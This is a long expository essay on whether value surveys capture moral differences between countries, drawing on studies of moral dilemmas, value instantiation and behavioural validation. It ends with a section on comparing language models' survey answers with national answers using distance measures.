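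Three different questionnaires led to the same conclusion, which is reassuring. Fischer and Schwartz also say they ruled out response styles and the reference-group effect as explanations. The conclusion depends heavily on this, because a strong reference-group effect could make a substantial share look tiny.

Sheppard and colleagues cite an average share of 4% for the portrait questionnaire in 19 countries, which may come from the same European data. They conclude that Schwartz's values are consistent across cultures, but the 60–40 example shows why this doesn't follow. A small share also doesn't mean that people agree, because it can arise when people disagree with their compatriots about as much as with foreigners.

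Country accounts for a somewhat larger share of the variance in other moral measures. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, analysed a survey of 50,396 people in 67 countries. They allowed for age, gender, people's view of their own social status and national income inequality. Country then accounted for 12% of the remaining variance in how central morality was to people's sense of themselves, 10% in ratings of cooperative behaviour such as helping relatives, and 4% in how wide a range of beings people thought deserved moral concern.

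The survey also asked people how much they would give to charity if they received a typical day's income. This is more concrete than asking how much morality matters to them, but country accounted for a similar share of the variation, 11%. When Elbæk and colleagues used only the 28 countries with nationally representative samples, the figure for donations was still 11%, but the figure for moral identity fell to 8%. The choice of samples can affect these estimates as much as the choice of question.

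The table gives approximate shares for the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with all 19 countries and without Japan. They are calculated from the means and standard deviations that Atari and colleagues report.

| Foundation | Intercepts out of line | Country's share, all 19 | Country's share, without Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 14% | 7% |
| Equality | 21.9% | 10% | 7% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | 15% | 9% |
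| Loyalty | 24.6% | 19% | 13% |
| Authority | 16.7% | 17% | 8% |
| Purity | 39.5% | 31% | 30% |

Leaving out Japan alone halves the share for care and more than halves it for authority. Japanese respondents had the lowest average on every foundation except purity. The more likely explanation seems to be that they avoid high ratings, since earlier research found a preference for the middle of the scale in East Asia. But they may also care less about suffering, equality, merit, loyalty and authority than people in the other 18 countries.

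Purity has the largest share with or without Japan, but it is also the only foundation that failed the comparability test. The difference between Egypt and Ireland is too large to dismiss, so country probably matters more for purity than for care, though the exact figure of 31% is less reliable.

Noise is a minor problem here, because each score averages six items. By Atari and colleagues' estimates, it makes up about 10% of the variance in care scores within countries. Removing it would raise the share of variance in care scores that lies between countries only from 14% to about 15%.

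### Why shares from ratings and forced choices differ

Whether country accounts for a larger share of the variance in dilemmas than in loyalty ratings depends on which dilemma is used. If the ten countries in the earlier table of Trompenaars's results count equally, country accounts for about 23% of the variance in the car case, 9% in the insurance case and 3% in the restaurant case. The first figure is larger than the share for loyalty ratings, and the other two are smaller.

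The comparison would be misleading even with better samples, partly because a forced choice records less than a rating. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variance in an attitude that follows a bell curve. If researchers record only whether each person is above or below the middle, the share falls to about 6%. If they describe a case so extreme that only 5% of people approve, the share falls below 3%. People's attitudes are the same throughout, but the answers to the extreme case miss most of the differences between people and between countries.

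Countries also look less important in dilemmas because a verdict on the car dilemma is a single noisy answer, while a loyalty score averages out some of the noise across six answers. The choice of questions has the opposite effect, since researchers tend to pick dilemmas that divide people but values that many cultures recognise.

Researchers also can't test a single dilemma for invariance, because one answer from each person isn't enough to distinguish a different attitude from a different intercept. If Japanese respondents saw the insurance case as a test of loyalty to their employer, as Trompenaars suspected, only further cases or interviews could reveal it.

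For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask the same people both kinds of question about the same matter, using the same answer format. People could rate the importance of each value and the acceptability of each act on scales of equal length, or choose between two values and then between two acts. A seven-point scale of importance may still encourage different answering habits from a seven-point scale of acceptability, so it would be worth trying both formats.

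Each side would need several questions, so that researchers could estimate the noise and check the intercepts. They should choose the cases by topic, before they know which ones divide people. They would also need many countries. More respondents would hardly help, since Atari and colleagues had nearly 4,000 people and the share for care still depended on whether Japan was one of the 19 countries.

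## Why people who share a value can judge a case differently

Even in a fair comparison, people in two countries might rate honesty and loyalty alike but disagree about the friend in the car. This can happen without either measure being faulty, because people's verdicts also depend on their beliefs about the case and on what they think each value requires in it.

### From a value to a verdict

Someone who values both honesty and loyalty takes at least four steps to judge the car dilemma. They form beliefs about the facts, such as whether the friend will go to prison without their help. They recognise, or fail to recognise, that honesty and loyalty apply. They decide what each value requires, for example, whether loyalty means lying for the friend or only standing by him during the trial. Then they weigh the values against each other. People may take these steps in a different order, or without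 noticing.

A weighted sum shows how these steps can separate values from verdicts. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

score = (weight of honesty × strength of honesty in the case) − (weight of loyalty × strength of loyalty in the case)

The weight is how much a person cares about the value in general, which value surveys try to measure. The strength is how much they think is at stake for that value in this case. The strength depends on the other three steps, and it is zero if they don't recognise that the value applies. A positive score means telling the truth in court, and a negative score means lying for the friend.

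| Country | Weight of honesty | Weight of loyalty | Strength of honesty | Strength of loyalty | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | Tell the truth |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | Lie |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | +0.8 | Tell the truth |

People in countries A and B have identical values, but people in B see the friendship in this case as twice as strong as people in A do, which reverses their verdict. A value survey would show no difference between the two countries, so it would understate how much their people disagree in practice.

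For A and C, a survey would instead overstate their practical disagreement, because it would find quite different values even though they reach the same verdict. The difference in values would still matter in other cases. If honesty has a strength of 1, people in A will lie once the strength of loyalty exceeds 1.5, while people in C will lie only once it exceeds 9, so the two countries disagree about every case in between. Because people within a country differ, C would probably have a larger majority for telling the truth even in the original case.

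We can't tell from a single verdict whether someone gives loyalty a high weight or sees a strong tie in that case, because only the product of the two affects the score. Comparing verdicts across several cases can help. Trompenaars's Czech respondents sided with the rule much more often than his South Korean respondents in the car case, but less often in the insurance case. If the two groups differed only in the weight they gave to rules, the same group should have sided with the rule more often in both cases.

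People may not add up values like this at all. Someone who thinks lying under oath is always wrong won't do it, however strong the friendship is.

### Beliefs about harm and the boundary of morality

Some apparent disagreements about values are disagreements about facts. In 1987, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller reported that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated rules about food and clothing as universal moral obligations, while Americans saw some of them as conventions. One rule forbade widows from eating fish. Turiel, Killen and Helwig objected that people in Bhubaneswar believed fish stimulated a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans who shared this belief might have condemned her too, since they presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's spouse.

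To deal with this objection, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) used stories about acts that were offensive but seemed to harm nobody. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss each other passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

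The participants were 180 adults and 180 children in Recife, in Brazil's poor north-east, Porto Alegre, in its richer south, and Philadelphia. In each city, half had high social status and half had low. Interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt and whether the person should be stopped or punished. They also described two foreign countries, one where people often did the act and one where they never did, and asked whether both customs were all right or one was bad. Haidt and his co-authors took "one was bad" as a sign that people considered the act wrong everywhere. The table shows the average percentage of the five stories for which adults gave each answer.

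| City and status | Someone might be harmed | Stop or punish the person | Wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low | 40 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, high | 41 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, low | 51 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, high | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, low | 34 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, high | 28 | 19 | 14 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm, but they differed a lot in how often they condemned the act. The gap remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who had called a story both harmless and offensive. In Philadelphia, low-status adults then judged 60% of the acts to be wrong everywhere, compared with 10% for high-status adults. Different beliefs about harm therefore can't explain most of the disagreement. Many people seem to have thought that disrespect or disgust could make an act immoral even if it had no victim.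 A survey that asked only how much people cared about preventing harm would miss this.

Calling a foreign custom bad may not always be a moral judgement. Some people may only have meant that eating dogs is revolting. Others may condemn unfamiliar customs in general, since 40% of low-status adults in Recife also said it was wrong everywhere to wear ordinary clothes to a school that required a uniform. Such a tendency is less likely to explain the results for low-status adults in Philadelphia, only 10% of whom said the same.

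Status also mattered more than nationality among the adults. The gap between status groups in judging the acts to be wrong everywhere averaged about 43 percentage points, while the three cities were at most 10 points apart. Haidt later wrote that variation by social class was much greater than variation between Brazil and the United States. This wasn't true of the children's answers to the same question, where Recife and Philadelphia were 39 points apart and the gap between status groups averaged 29 points.

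The status groups differed in more than status. In Philadelphia, the high-status adults were White and recruited on a university walkway, while the low-status adults were Black and recruited outside a McDonald's. The study therefore can't show which of these differences mattered.

### What people think a value covers

Even when people agree that a value applies, they may disagree about what it requires. van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, give the example of two people driving their mothers to hospital in an emergency. One speeds out of care for their mother, while the other keeps to the limit out of care for everyone else on the road. Both could give the same answer to a survey question about how important it is to care for others.

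The instantiations of an abstract value are the concrete acts and situations that a person takes it to cover. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) selected 23 of Schwartz's values that they expected people in different countries to understand differently. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to each describe situations in which four of these values were important, so about 35 people in each country responded to each value.

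Hanel and his co-authors found fewer differences between countries than they expected, partly because people in the same country gave such varied examples. Only two examples differed by more than 50 percentage points. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians but 3% of Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin. For creativity, 57% of British participants but 6% of Indians mentioned art. Both differences involve the Indian participants, whose answers the researchers often struggled to interpret. They answered in English, which wasn't the first language of most of them. But such small samples could also easily miss moderate differences.

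People also leave out what they take for granted. The Indian participants hardly mentioned saving water as a way of protecting the environment, even though people in their region have to save it every day. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, or seen it as a necessity rather than a way to help the environment.

In a second study, Hanel and colleagues gave 677 Brazilian and British students concrete examples and asked which of six values each example promoted. The British students clearly favoured the expected value for 110 of 137 examples, and the Brazilian students did so for 94 of 138. These included every example of honesty and loyalty in both countries.

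The Brazilians matched only 34 of the 46 examples typical of Britain, while the British matched 45. Hanel and colleagues report that this difference isn't statistically significant, but they compared 34 with 45 without taking into account that both are out of 46. The Brazilians failed to match 12 examples and the British failed to match one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the British matched about as many of the typically Brazilian examples as the Brazilians did, so foreign examples were not always harder to recognise.

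A few examples meant different things in Brazil and Britain. Among Brazilian participants, 84% linked "living your own life and not following the crowd" to self-discipline, while 83% of British participants linked it to freedom. In Schwartz's theory, these two values are in tension.

Matching an example to a value is easier than deciding what the value requires. Someone may recognise that keeping a secret is loyal without thinking that loyalty requires them to keep a friend's secret from a court. The high agreement between Brazilian and British students therefore does not rule out disagreement about the car dilemma.

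Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research with a clearer example of people who share a value but differ on what it covers. People in Turkey valued equality as much as people in other European countries did, but supported gender equality less. In most of the other countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey they tended to support it slightly less. How highly people in Turkey rate equality would therefore be a poor guide to what they think about the treatment of women.

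### Weighing duties to friends against justice

People often have to choose between values that they would rate as equally important in a questionnaire. Van den Berg and his co-authors imagine a civil servant who generally puts fairness before loyalty. He would probably refuse to give a friend a permit without due procedure. But if the friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would save the friend rather than toss a coin. His weights in the weighted sum are the same in both cases, but loyalty is much more strongly at stake in the second.

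Miller and Bersoff (1992) asked people in India and the United States to choose between justice and an obligation to another person, which is the same conflict as in the car dilemma. Most Indians gave priority to the obligation, while most Americans gave priority to justice.

Indians may put personal obligations ahead of justice more often than Americans because they give those obligations more weight, or because they are more likely to see an obligation in the first place. In a 1990 study by Miller, Bersoff and Harwood, North Americans saw helping friends and strangers in various situations as a personal choice, while almost all Indians saw it as a moral obligation. If Americans regard help as optional, they have less reason to put helping a friend ahead of justice, even if they care just as much about their friends.

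People may also differ in what they think makes an obligation strong. Miller and Bersoff found in 1998 that Indians judged the responsibility to help someone in need to be the same however much the helper liked that person, in every relationship studied. Americans made the same judgement about parents' responsibility, which suggests that liking did matter to them in some other relationships. The words "close friend" in the car dilemma might therefore suggest a duty to some people and affection to others.

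Researchers can distinguish the weight of a value from its strength in a case by varying how much is at stake on each side. Smetana, Killen and Turiel (1991) did this in *Children's Reasoning about Interpersonal and Moral Conflicts*, using stories that set justice against personal relationships. Forty-eight children, aged about 8 to 14, judged four versions of each conflict and generally put justice and rights before friendship. Researchers could use such stories in several countries to see how much a friend must stand to lose before people put the friend first. In countries where people give loyalty more weight, they should put the friend first when the friend has less to lose, and do so in stories on many topics. If they do so in only one story, they probably see something special in that case.

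### General values and everyday behaviour

If many steps separate a value from a verdict, values should predict behaviour even less well, because people who reach a verdict must still intend to act on it and then do so. Van den Berg and his co-authors tested this in three Dutch studies. They report most effects as standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations behaviour changes by when a value score rises by one standard deviation and age, gender and education stay the same.

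The first study used survey answers from 2,320 people about how relevant care and fairness were to their moral judgements. Their scores did not significantly predict whether they volunteered for humanitarian, environmental, religious and similar organisations, or how many hours a week they spent caring informally for others (coefficient 0.03).

In the second study, 1,396 people, mostly young and highly educated, reported how far they had followed the Dutch government's COVID-19 rules in spring 2020. Fairness had the largest effects, on social distancing (0.15) and personal hygiene (0.10). Group loyalty had effects of 0.06 to 0.08. Four general values explained only 1.3 to 2.7% of the variance in each kind of behaviour beyond what age, gender and education explained.

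In the third study, researchers compared general values with values about animals among 2,379 people. General care and fairness did not predict how often people ate chicken (0.01) and barely predicted how often they ate meat substitutes (0.07). Concern for animals weakly predicted eating chicken less often (−0.07) and more strongly predicted eating meat substitutes more often (0.23). The general questions were about whether "someone" suffered or was treated unfairly, and many respondents may not have thought of a chicken as someone. If so, people who shared a concern about suffering disagreed about whose suffering counts.

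Answers to the general questions were more consistent with one another, so greater reliability doesn't explain why the specific questions did better. But the effect on meat substitutes could partly run the other way, since people who give up meat for their health or to save money may come to care more about animals.

van den Berg and colleagues conclude that general moral values are poor predictors of concrete moral behaviour, though they call for further research before anyone treats this as settled. An important weakness is that people reported their own behaviour. Those who like to appear fair may also exaggerate how well they followed the rules, which would make fairness look like a better predictor than it is. This is a particular risk in the second study, where people answered both sets of questions in the same survey. In the other two studies, a month or more separated the surveys.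 Van den Berg and colleagues point out that any exaggeration in the second study would mean that the true effects were even weaker.

But self-reports can also hide a real effect. Few people remember exactly how many days they ate chicken in the past four weeks, and random errors in their answers weaken correlations. If nearly everyone claims to have followed a rule, there is also little variation for values to explain.

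Random error may have made the link between fairness and social distancing look weaker than it is. The scales for both in the second study had a reliability of about 0.6, where 1 means no random error. If the coefficient of 0.15 were a simple correlation, correcting for this error would raise it to roughly 0.24, and the share of variance that fairness explained would rise from about 2% to 6%, which is still weak. Van den Berg and colleagues also analysed each question separately to check whether unreliable scales had affected their results, and again found only weak effects. This check isn't very informative, because answers to single questions usually contain more random error than scales do.

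The choice of behaviours is a bigger problem than the use of self-reports. People can't provide informal care if nobody close to them needs it, and someone who eats less chicken may eat more beef instead. Van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge the problem with chicken, and that some people may not see eating meat or washing their hands as moral matters. They didn't ask participants what was right in each situation, so their results can't show whether values lost their influence before or after participants reached a verdict.

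General values may also predict a broad pattern of behaviour better than they predict any single act. Suppose a value correlates at 0.15 with each of 20 acts, and each pair of acts correlates at 0.10. The value would then correlate at about 0.39 with the number of those acts a person performs. The results are therefore good evidence against using a general value score to predict whether someone eats meat, but weaker evidence that such scores predict overall behaviour poorly.

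All three studies also compared people within one country. Chance differences between individuals, such as whether they have a sick parent, may largely cancel out in a national average. Countries' value scores could therefore predict their average behaviour better than individual scores predict individual behaviour. But country scores could also be worse predictors if circumstances differ between countries. For example, people in a country without public nursing care may spend more time looking after their relatives than people elsewhere, even if they value care no more.

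## Studies that set value scores against judgements and behaviour

To test how well value scores predict what people in different countries judge or do, researchers would ideally compare them with an independent measure of the same values, one without the faults of rating scales. They have tried expert opinion, conduct and people's judgements of particular acts. None of these is fully independent, and each has its own problems.

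### Experts on China and the United States

Peng, Nisbett and Wong (1997), in *Validity problems comparing values across cultures and possible solutions*, compared the differences between Chinese and American respondents with those predicted by experts who knew both cultures well. The respondents rated and ranked abstract values and chose between options in concrete scenarios. Suppose the experts expected Chinese respondents to care much more than Americans about humility, slightly more about tradition and less about choosing their own goals. If ratings measure values accurately, the gaps between the two groups' ratings should follow the same pattern.

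According to Heine and colleagues, the value ratings explained virtually none of the variance in the experts' predictions, whereas answers to scenarios about the same values matched those predictions. Peng and colleagues also found that rankings gave unstable and inconsistent results.

Peng and colleagues suggested the reference-group effect and deprivation as explanations but tested neither. The simplest form of the reference-group effect isn't enough to destroy the match, because it shrinks every gap in proportion and leaves the pattern largely intact. The effect would have to remove nearly all of every gap, or far more of some gaps than of others. Deprivation could also destroy the match by reversing some of the gaps.

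The result is therefore evidence that ratings get the pattern of differences wrong, not that they understate the amount.

All this assumes that the experts were right, but like the experts on Japan, they may have been repeating stereotypes. The scenarios provide some evidence against this, because respondents were choosing between options, not describing their nation, and their choices should not have matched the experts' predictions if those were baseless. But the researchers could have produced a match by writing scenarios about situations in which they already expected the two groups to differ.

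I think a bigger problem is that experts know a culture largely from how its people behave.

 

Suppose many Singaporeans let their parents choose their careers but wish they didn't have to. An expert would probably say that Singaporeans care little about choosing their own goals, and a scenario about what someone would do might give the same result. Singaporeans' ratings of how important it is to choose one's own goals would differ from both, but would accurately reflect what they want. Judging methods by expert opinion may therefore favour scenarios because they are closer to conduct, even if ratings are better at measuring aspirations.

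Experts are also of little use for large surveys, because nobody knows 60 countries well enough to compare them all.

### Honour, grammar and other outside evidence

Value scores can be checked against behaviour, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a culture. The best-known example concerns honour in the American South. According to Heine and colleagues, Nisbett and Cohen found only weak differences between Southerners and Northerners in their stated attitudes to physical aggression, but stronger differences in archives, field studies, physiological measurements and observed behaviour.

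This is some of the most direct evidence that questionnaires understate a cultural difference, but it has two limits. First, the attitude questions may have been too general. If Southerners accept violence mainly as a response to an insult, they could answer questions about aggression much as Northerners do, and a question about insults might have revealed the difference without any experiment. Second, physiology and behaviour aren't moral judgements, since a man whose body reacts strongly to an insult may still believe it would be wrong to hit anyone.

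Researchers can also check country scores against facts that don't depend on how people see themselves. Hofstede's individualism scores came from IBM employees in 40 countries, and the United States scored highest. Heine and colleagues report that these scores correlate with whether a country's main language lets speakers leave out pronouns, and with whether people's well-being depends more on positive feelings or on living up to norms.

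Yet some of the questions behind the scores have no obvious connection with individualism. For example, employees who wanted good lighting and ventilation at work counted as less individualistic. Heine and colleagues conclude that the rough order of the countries may be right even if the method is unsound. Grammar also can't show how far apart the countries are, so it can't help determine whether the scores understate their differences.

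### Survey answers and games for money

Economic games let researchers observe behaviour under the same rules everywhere. For *World Values Survey Response and Behavior* (2015), Kistler, Thöni and Welzel invited the roughly 2,000 Germans who had just taken part in the World Values Survey to play several games online. The journal version is titled *Survey Response and Observed Behavior*.

In one game, two players who never met each had 100 Talers, an invented currency, and decided how many to put into a common pool. The organisers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally:

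earnings = 100 − own contribution + 0.75 × (own contribution + partner's contribution)

If both players contribute everything, each earns 150. If only one does and the other contributes nothing, the contributor earns 75 and the other earns 175. A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing, although both do better if both contribute than if neither does.

Kistler and colleagues compared players' choices with two value scores, each based on 12 survey questions. People with stronger emancipative values, which emphasise equal freedoms in areas such as gender roles and lifestyle, contributed more to the pool and gave more to charity. People with stronger secular values, which involve distance from religious, national and other authority, invested more in production and less in protecting their property.

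The connection is interesting because few of the questions were about generosity. A wish to look good is also less likely to explain it than to explain a correlation between two sets of survey answers, because generosity in the games could cost players money. However, the organisers paid only 13 randomly chosen participants, an average of €305 each, so most players' choices cost them nothing in the end.

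Kistler and colleagues write that emancipative values "motivate" cooperation, but their comparison can't show that the values cause it. Something else, such as growing up in a secure home, could encourage both. They also found only a weak link between emancipative values and honesty in another task. Because all the participants lived in Germany, the results show that survey answers can predict differences between individuals, but not that country scores predict differences between countries.

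Culture can also affect how people interpret games. Kistler and colleagues used graphics and little text to reduce translation problems, but people may still see a common pool as a tax in one country and as help for a neighbour in another.

### Sexual matters and dishonesty

Countries' value scores predict moral attitudes on some subjects better than on others. *Do cultural values predict individuals' moral attitudes?* (Vauclair and Fischer, 2011) compared Schwartz's country scores with World Values Survey ratings of how justifiable various acts are, using data from more than 40 countries. The ratings fell into two groups, one about personal and sexual matters and the other about dishonest or illegal acts.

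People were more lenient about personal and sexual matters in countries that valued autonomy (individual independence) over embeddedness (tradition and group unity). This held after the researchers allowed for individual differences and economic development. They found no link between cultural values and attitudes to dishonesty.

Vauclair and Fischer had predicted this contrast, reasoning that ideas about the self vary between cultures, while the rejection of dishonesty has evolutionary roots. The contrast could also come from the scale, because most people answered "never justifiable" for selfish lies, which left little variation for values to explain. Neither autonomy nor embeddedness is mainly about honesty, so a country score for honesty might have predicted these judgements better, although it would probably vary little between countries too.

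In *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015) asked 1,456 students in eight countries to rate how wrong five personal and sexual matters are: suicide, euthanasia, prostitution, divorce and abortion. The scale ran from 1 ("not wrong at all") to 5 ("extremely wrong"), and country averages ranged from 2.12 in Finland to 3.83 in the Philippines.

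The students also rated how important each value was to them and whether their society expected them to pursue it or left them free to choose. Half the students rated one random selection of Schwartz's values, and the other half rated a different one. The researchers subtracted each person's average for conservation (values such as tradition and security) from their average for openness to change (values such as independence and excitement).

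Students who personally put openness first were more lenient. The correlation between their scores for this priority and the wrongness ratings was −0.38 with the first list of values and −0.53 with the second. The correlations were much weaker for what students thought society expected of them, at −0.10 and −0.01.

The results for country averages were different. Students were more lenient in countries where the average student personally favoured openness, and also where students on average thought society expected it. Vauclair and colleagues suggest that individuals' impressions of what society expects contain a lot of noise, which averaging removes. They conclude that values with social force, and not mere personal preferences, guide moral attitudes. However, their data can't separate the two at country level, because the country averages for personal and expected values correlated at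 0.85 on one list and 0.67 on the other.

Personal values seem to predict attitudes better between countries than between individuals. The reported figures imply that the eight countries' average values and average attitudes correlate at about −0.75 with the first list and −0.9 with the second. But with only eight countries, a correlation of −0.75 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to −0.95. The second list doesn't remove this uncertainty, because students from the same eight countries rated it.

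### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

Studies of more countries give a firmer answer, and they also cover less controversial acts than abortion. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in ten situations, for example singing on a bus or arguing at a funeral. The main analysis covered 17,288 people in 71 societies.

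The researchers measured what they call individualistic morality with nine short conflicts. In one, people had to say what is right when someone must either cause another person pain or be disloyal to their own kin. People scored higher if they put preventing harm, unfairness or restrictions on freedom ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. These questions require a choice but don't specify the people or the stakes, so they fall somewhere between value ratings and dilemmas.

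Individualistic morality predicted more permissive judgements. Ratings of appropriateness, on a six-point scale, rose by 0.28 points for each additional point on the morality score. Morality scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, which implies a gap of about 0.9 points between the two countries' appropriateness ratings. The main findings did not change after allowing for national income, or for similarities between countries that are neighbours or speak related languages.

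Societies ranked in much the same order on ordinary survey questions as on these conflicts. The morality score correlated at 0.90 with attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and at 0.81 with a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, even though people rated each concern separately there. Eriksson and colleagues had subtracted each person's average rating for loyalty, authority and purity from their average for the other concerns, which removes a general habit of giving high ratings. Ratings may therefore rank countries fairly accurately when researchers use them to compare priorities.

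One reason for caution is that the participants were volunteers with an average age of 27. Another is that tests suggested some of the nine conflicts worked differently across societies. But the samples' attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce correlated at 0.72 with those in representative surveys, so the samples seem to reflect real differences between countries.

A prediction that holds across countries may still fail over time. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with ratings collected in 22 of the same societies about 20 years earlier. They assumed that morality had become more individualistic and so predicted that people would be more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but people had become stricter about it. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as harming others by offending them. The earlier study had not included their morality score, so it is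 also possible that values did not change as they assumed.

### How much particular concerns matter

Values might predict which details people respond to, in addition to how strict they are overall. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by comparing what people in each society said mattered to them with what affected their judgements.

Some participants said whether someone who disapproved of a given behaviour would mainly find it inconsiderate, vulgar or lacking in sense. The researchers then calculated how far each society's ratings of appropriateness fell as more people named each concern. If ratings were 3 points lower when everybody called a behaviour inconsiderate than when nobody did, inconsiderateness would have a weight of 3 in that society. Participants also reported directly how relevant each concern was to their judgements.

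Across the 71 societies, the correlation between reported relevance and actual weight was 0.84 for inconsiderateness, 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lacking sense. Eriksson and colleagues describe the two measures as broadly consistent, which is fair for inconsiderateness. But reported relevance accounts for only about 14% of the variation between societies in the weight given to vulgarity, and 6% for lacking sense.

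People may not realise how much vulgarity affects them, or they may judge their own sensitivity by local standards. The estimated weights may also be unreliable. Whether people consider something vulgar depends almost entirely on the behaviour rather than the situation, so the weight of vulgarity is estimated largely from comparisons between just 15 kinds of behaviour.

Another test is how much physical force affects people's judgements in trolley problems. Bago and colleagues had found no strong link between these judgements and individualism or collectivism. *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* (Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana, 2025) looked at other country characteristics in two datasets covering 57 samples from 23 countries.

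Force made less difference in countries that scored higher on mastery, the Schwartz cultural value that stresses ambition and changing the world to suit one's goals. It also made less difference in countries with strict social norms, and in those where people tend to believe in fate or a higher power and also believe that effort is rewarded. Couto and colleagues see these results as evidence that culture shapes moral judgement.

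It isn't obvious why ambition should make physical force less objectionable. Researchers who examine several characteristics across only 23 countries can easily find an association by chance, so the result for mastery needs confirmation in other countries. If it holds up, value scores can help to predict how much weight people give to physical force in their moral judgements, even though no value questionnaire covers it.

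### Whether surveys understate the amount of variation

At country level, value scores predict attitudes to personal and sexual matters. Scores that measure priorities between values also predict how permissive people are about everyday behaviour. There is no good evidence that value scores predict attitudes to dishonesty, and they have had mixed success in predicting how much weight people give to particular details. For individuals, personal values predict attitudes on closely related subjects moderately well. The German games suggest that personal values can also predict some conduct, although general values explained very little of what people reported doing in the Dutch studies.

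Value scores can predict moral judgements well and still understate how much countries differ. To test for this, researchers have to compare how much the scores and the judgements each vary across countries.

Eriksson and colleagues describe the variation between societies in everyday norms as relatively small, although they found considerable variation in individualistic morality. They were comparing the variation between societies with the variation between situations, and they had chosen situations as different as a party and a funeral. Differences between societies would look small beside that contrast even if country accounted for much of the disagreement about each behaviour. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that concrete questions reveal more variation.

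The eight-country student survey allows a more direct comparison because the same people rated both values and acts. Calculations from Vauclair and colleagues' figures suggest that, among students who received the first list of values, country accounted for about 27% of the variance in wrongness ratings but only about 15% of the variance in personal value scores. Among students who received the second list, country accounted for about 25% of the variance in both measures.

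In the first result, value scores seem to understate moral variation between countries, and in the second they don't, but the two groups differed mainly in which list of Schwartz's values they rated. The value scores were also not very reliable. If noise made up half of the variance within countries in values and a quarter of it in wrongness ratings, then without that noise the share of variance between countries would be lower for values than for wrongness with the first list (26% against 33%), but higher with the second (40% against 31%).

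Even a clear result would have been about types of act rather than described cases, and countries are known to disagree about all five acts. None of these studies therefore shows that value surveys in general understate moral variation. The evidence from the American South comes closest, but it concerns one kind of conduct in two parts of one country.

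## Comparing language models with human survey answers

Researchers also use value surveys to find out whose values a language model's answers resemble. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. Researchers give it the survey questions and calculate how far its answers are from those of people in each country. They are treating the model like another country, so whatever makes two countries hard to compare also affects this comparison. The same model can also give different answers depending on how researchers ask.

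### From questions to distances

A researcher who wants a language model to rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10, has to choose a language, decide whether to mention a country, and either ask for only a number or let the model write out its reasoning first. She also has to choose how each word is picked from the probabilities the model calculates for every possible next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so it should give the same answer every time. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs produce a spread of answers, a little like a sample of respondents.

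*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) divides the variation in models' answers into random noise between runs, the effect of the prompt's wording, and differences between models. Only the differences between models could be a cultural signal, and a researcher who asks each question once, in one wording, can't separate them from noise and wording effects.

The simplest measure of distance compares averages. Researchers convert all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate:

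mean squared distance = average over all questions of (model's mean − country's mean)²

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the whole distribution of answers. For one question it is:

KL divergence = sum over all answers of model's share × ln(model's share / country's share)

The measure is zero if the model gives each answer as often as people in the country do, and it grows when the model often gives answers that are rare among them.

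An invented question has three possible answers, scored 0 for never justifiable, 0.5 for sometimes and 1 for always. The country's respondents are divided, while Model A's answer is "sometimes" in every run.

| | Never | Sometimes | Always | Mean | Squared distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | | |
| Model A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 1.61 |
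| Model B | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Model A matches the country's average exactly, but only a fifth of the country's people would give its answer. Model B misses the average slightly but reproduces the disagreement among people almost exactly. Model A scores better on mean squared distance, and Model B scores better on KL divergence.

KL divergence, however, ignores the order of the answers, so it penalizes confusing "never" with "always" no more than confusing "never" with an equally common "sometimes". Some researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. For Model B, 10% of the answers would have to move the full length of the scale, so the distance is 0.1. For Model A, 80% would have to move half the length, so the distance is 0.4.

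### The first comparisons

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, objected to claims that language models respond like "humans", as if all humans responded alike. They put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

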